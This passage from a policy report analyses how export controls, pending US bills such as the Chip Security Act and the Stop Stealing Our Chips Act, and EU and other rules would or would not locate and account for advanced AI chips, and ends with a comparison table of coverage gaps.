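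The rules also deliberately exempt data centres whose only service to restricted companies is running recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. These data centres need no licence if the exporter reports the arrangement. Another gap follows from the structure of export law. The licence duty concerns overseas sites, so it doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

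The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to regulate rented computing, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. If a court agreed, much of the rented computing abroad could fall outside the controls again.

### The Chip Security Act

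The main American proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The Senate text that U.S. Congress first published would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a House version in March 2026, Asianet Newsable reported. The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025), gives the vote as 42 to 0.

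A later version is less strict about the method. Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor, offered it in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be location verification by signal delay, a periodic inspection or a statement from an American company that it can account for all its chips.

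That last option matters because American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Their foreign data centres could comply by certifying their own inventories, as long as Commerce accepted that they kept secure control of the chips through repair and disposal. These certifications would give officials a list to audit but little independent evidence that it was correct.

Huizenga's text also authorizes Commerce to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. Designers, manufacturers, sellers and others involved in an export would have to supply the information if Commerce asked. The record is the closest American equivalent to the chip registry that CNAS proposed, but Commerce would not have to keep it.

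Several exclusions limit what the record could cover. The amendment does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States, and it leaves out gaming cards, ordinary processors and network switches. It also exempts manufacturers from the security requirement unless they design the chip themselves, although Commerce could still ask them for information. A chip exported before the rule that stays with the same holder would probably need no new mechanism, but Commerce could still check its location because the text lets officials verify chips that companies have already exported.

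The timetable would leave many chips outside the first requirement. If the act became law at the end of 2026, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to finish the rule. If the world's stock grew from 50 million to 100 million H100-equivalents during 2027, companies would have sold another 50 million before the requirement took effect. Stronger mechanisms could come later, but Commerce would have up to two years to assess them and up to two more to require them.

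Even a complete record would show only where chips were. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or hardware changes, and it does not require metering of the computation chips perform. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, another sponsor, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to check that it had a valid operating licence before connecting. Foster's proposal resembles the firmware licences described earlier, which would need much stronger security than a location check.

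Accounts of the Chip Security Act's progress differ. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's defence bill already contained the act, while Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described it two days later as still under consideration. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that lawmakers were circulating revised language. Congress had not passed the act by 3 December. That day, an advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass as high as 65%. The advocate leads a group that campaigns on AI safety, so the forecast is hardly neutral.

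### Paying informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people to report chip smuggling. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that informants would receive 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information. BIS would have to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days and begin a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. Employers could not punish staff for lawful reports.

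The effect could be substantial even without a registry. In the earlier example of 20 insiders, doubling each one's 1% yearly chance of reporting would raise the chance of at least one report from 18% to 33%. But the bill rewards only reports of export violations. An engineer who knew of an undeclared training cluster in Texas could not claim a reward, because the cluster would break no export rule.

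### Laws about models and developers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission and document the computing it used. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, who must publish information about safety and report serious incidents. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. South Korea's AI Basic Act also bases safety duties on the amount of computing used to train a system.

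None of these laws creates an inventory of chips. A regulator who receives a training compute total has no independent list of hardware to check it against, so a developer that understated its total or hid a model would be hard to catch.

Duties on models have one advantage over export controls because they apply regardless of hardware. A developer that offers a model in the EU has the same duties whether it trained on new Nvidia chips, Huawei chips or rented machines in Brazil. These laws therefore have few gaps for developers that report honestly, and a hardware inventory would mainly help regulators check those that don't.

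### Registers of buildings

The EU's energy-efficiency rules also require owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each site's location, energy use and other details every year. A 500-kilowatt site could hold roughly 350 to 500 H100s. The reports don't include the number of AI chips, but a verifier could use them to choose buildings to inspect.

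China requires providers of some public AI services to register their algorithms. In 2025 its industry ministry planned common identifiers for public computing resources, to make spare capacity easier to use. Neither measure creates a full inventory of chips, and no published Chinese rule appears to require private owners to list theirs.

Since July 2025, companies have needed a Malaysian permit to export or tranship advanced AI chips of American origin. The permits give Malaysia a record of declared departures, which it could compare with American records of chips arriving in Malaysia. They don't cover chips that stay in the country, and they presumably miss chips that are smuggled out.

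### Where a national rule stops

America's Foreign Direct Product Rule still applies to advanced chips worldwide. The November rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to overcome a presumption that some advanced chips they make are for AI data centres. This puts part of the burden on factories, which are the best places to count chips, but only a few of the world's factories cooperate with American rules.

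China's own factories are the main exception. American officials have said that using some of Huawei's AI chips may violate export controls. That claim may discourage foreign buyers, but it gives BIS no information about how many chips Huawei has made or where they are. The proposed Match Act would address future production by pressing allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, but it would leave existing chips uncounted.

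A state outside an agreement has no duty to report, so exporters must rely on the conditions they attach to sales. The state has a reason to meet those conditions while it wants more chips or repairs, but that reason weakens once it has enough hardware or another supplier. Blacklisting a buyer has the same weakness. BIS added Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in the smuggling investigation described earlier, to its Entity List on 23 November. The listing restricts new supplies to the company but doesn't locate the chips that Nvidia couldn't find in its survey.

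Military exemptions can create gaps even in participating states. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU's energy reporting rules exempt data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. Governments have good reasons to protect such sites, but unlike an exemption for small clusters, these exemptions have no size limit. A military data centre could hold far more than the 3,200 H100s needed for a 90-day violation. An agreement could require each state to declare the total number of chips it assigns to military use without naming the sites. Other states could then subtract that number from factory output, though they would have little way to check it.

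### Customer checks and conditions on transfer

Customer checks are the most developed remedy for rented computing. Under the November rule, suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have ties to restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's own checks, including who owns or controls its customers. A data centre's failure to provide enough information is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping, so an operator that refuses to answer can lose its next delivery.

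These checks identify the customer better than they identify the work. A customer in an unrestricted country might train a model and then supply it to a Chinese company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers this arrangement, and that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Such awareness will be hard to prove because the cloud company may see only an ordinary customer and an encrypted job. A broader training rule would need checks on every large customer, wherever it was based, and the totals of chip use that cloud companies already record for billing.

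Transfer conditions extend the duty to later owners. When a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that using the chips to serve restricted companies above the limit would require one. Rule-makers could also require each buyer to register the chip and pass the same requirements on to the next buyer. This would create a chain of custody, although a buyer who planned to smuggle the chips would ignore the requirements.

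Suppliers can also impose duties by contract before a government does, as Nvidia did when it required foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. A contract can take effect faster than a regulation and needs no treaty. However, TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalties for customers that don't comply. Nvidia could also relax the requirement if it began to lose sales.

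### Objections from chipmakers and importing states

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the mandates. Newsroom America reported that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster supports the bill, which is a reason for some caution about his account. Still, Nvidia's own software already estimates chips' locations, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, though it doesn't show that tracking would withstand a determined smuggler.

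In October 2026, Nvidia also described known diversion as insignificant and "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips is far larger, at about a third of China's AI computing, partly because it allows for undetected cases.

The concern about competition is stronger. If American chips come with inspections and tracking while foreign chips don't, some buyers may switch suppliers, and the verifier would be unable to track their new hardware. Huizenga's amendment would therefore let Commerce waive the requirements, but only after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that other export powers have not dealt with the supply of uncovered foreign chips. A waiver might protect American sales, but it would also remove tracking from American chips.

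Importing states object to the unequal treatment. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in the same city can receive without one. BIS can defend this as a response to the risk of diversion, but the rule also gives American companies a commercial advantage. Local privacy law may create further conflicts, and Huizenga's amendment requires Commerce to allow some flexibility where a country restricts the transfer of data abroad.

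Rival states have a more basic objection, which is that tracking features could threaten their security. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and cited calls in Congress for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A location check that reveals only a rough area would expose little, but a Chinese buyer cannot easily verify that the software does nothing else.

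### The rules compared

The table compares these rules with the main classes of unmetered hardware. "Reach" means that a rule creates some duty or power concerning the hardware, even if that duty or power falls well short of locating or metering it.

| Rule and who must act | Data-centre chips already sold | Small clusters | Consumer GPUs | Clusters declared as non-AI | Smuggled chips | Chips from unmonitored factories |
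|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former US order: cluster owners | Only in very large clusters | No | No, in practice | Yes, if large and able to train AI | No | Only in very large clusters it covered |
| US export controls: suppliers and holders | Abroad, if the chips move or their use changes | Yes for shipments, no for rentals below the limit | Only the fastest | Yes, with an exception for recommendation systems | Banned but not located | Claimed in part but not counted |
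| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text (pending): exporters and owners | Abroad, mainly if the chips move | Yes, abroad | No | Yes, if the chips are for AI data centres | Could reveal covered chips that go missing | No |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (pending): BIS, with voluntary informants | No | No | Only if export controls cover them | No | Yes, if somebody reports them | No |
| EU AI Act and SB 53: model developers | No | No | No | No | No | No |
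| EU energy reporting: data-centre owners | Building only | No, if the site is below 500 kW | No | Building only | Building only | Building only |
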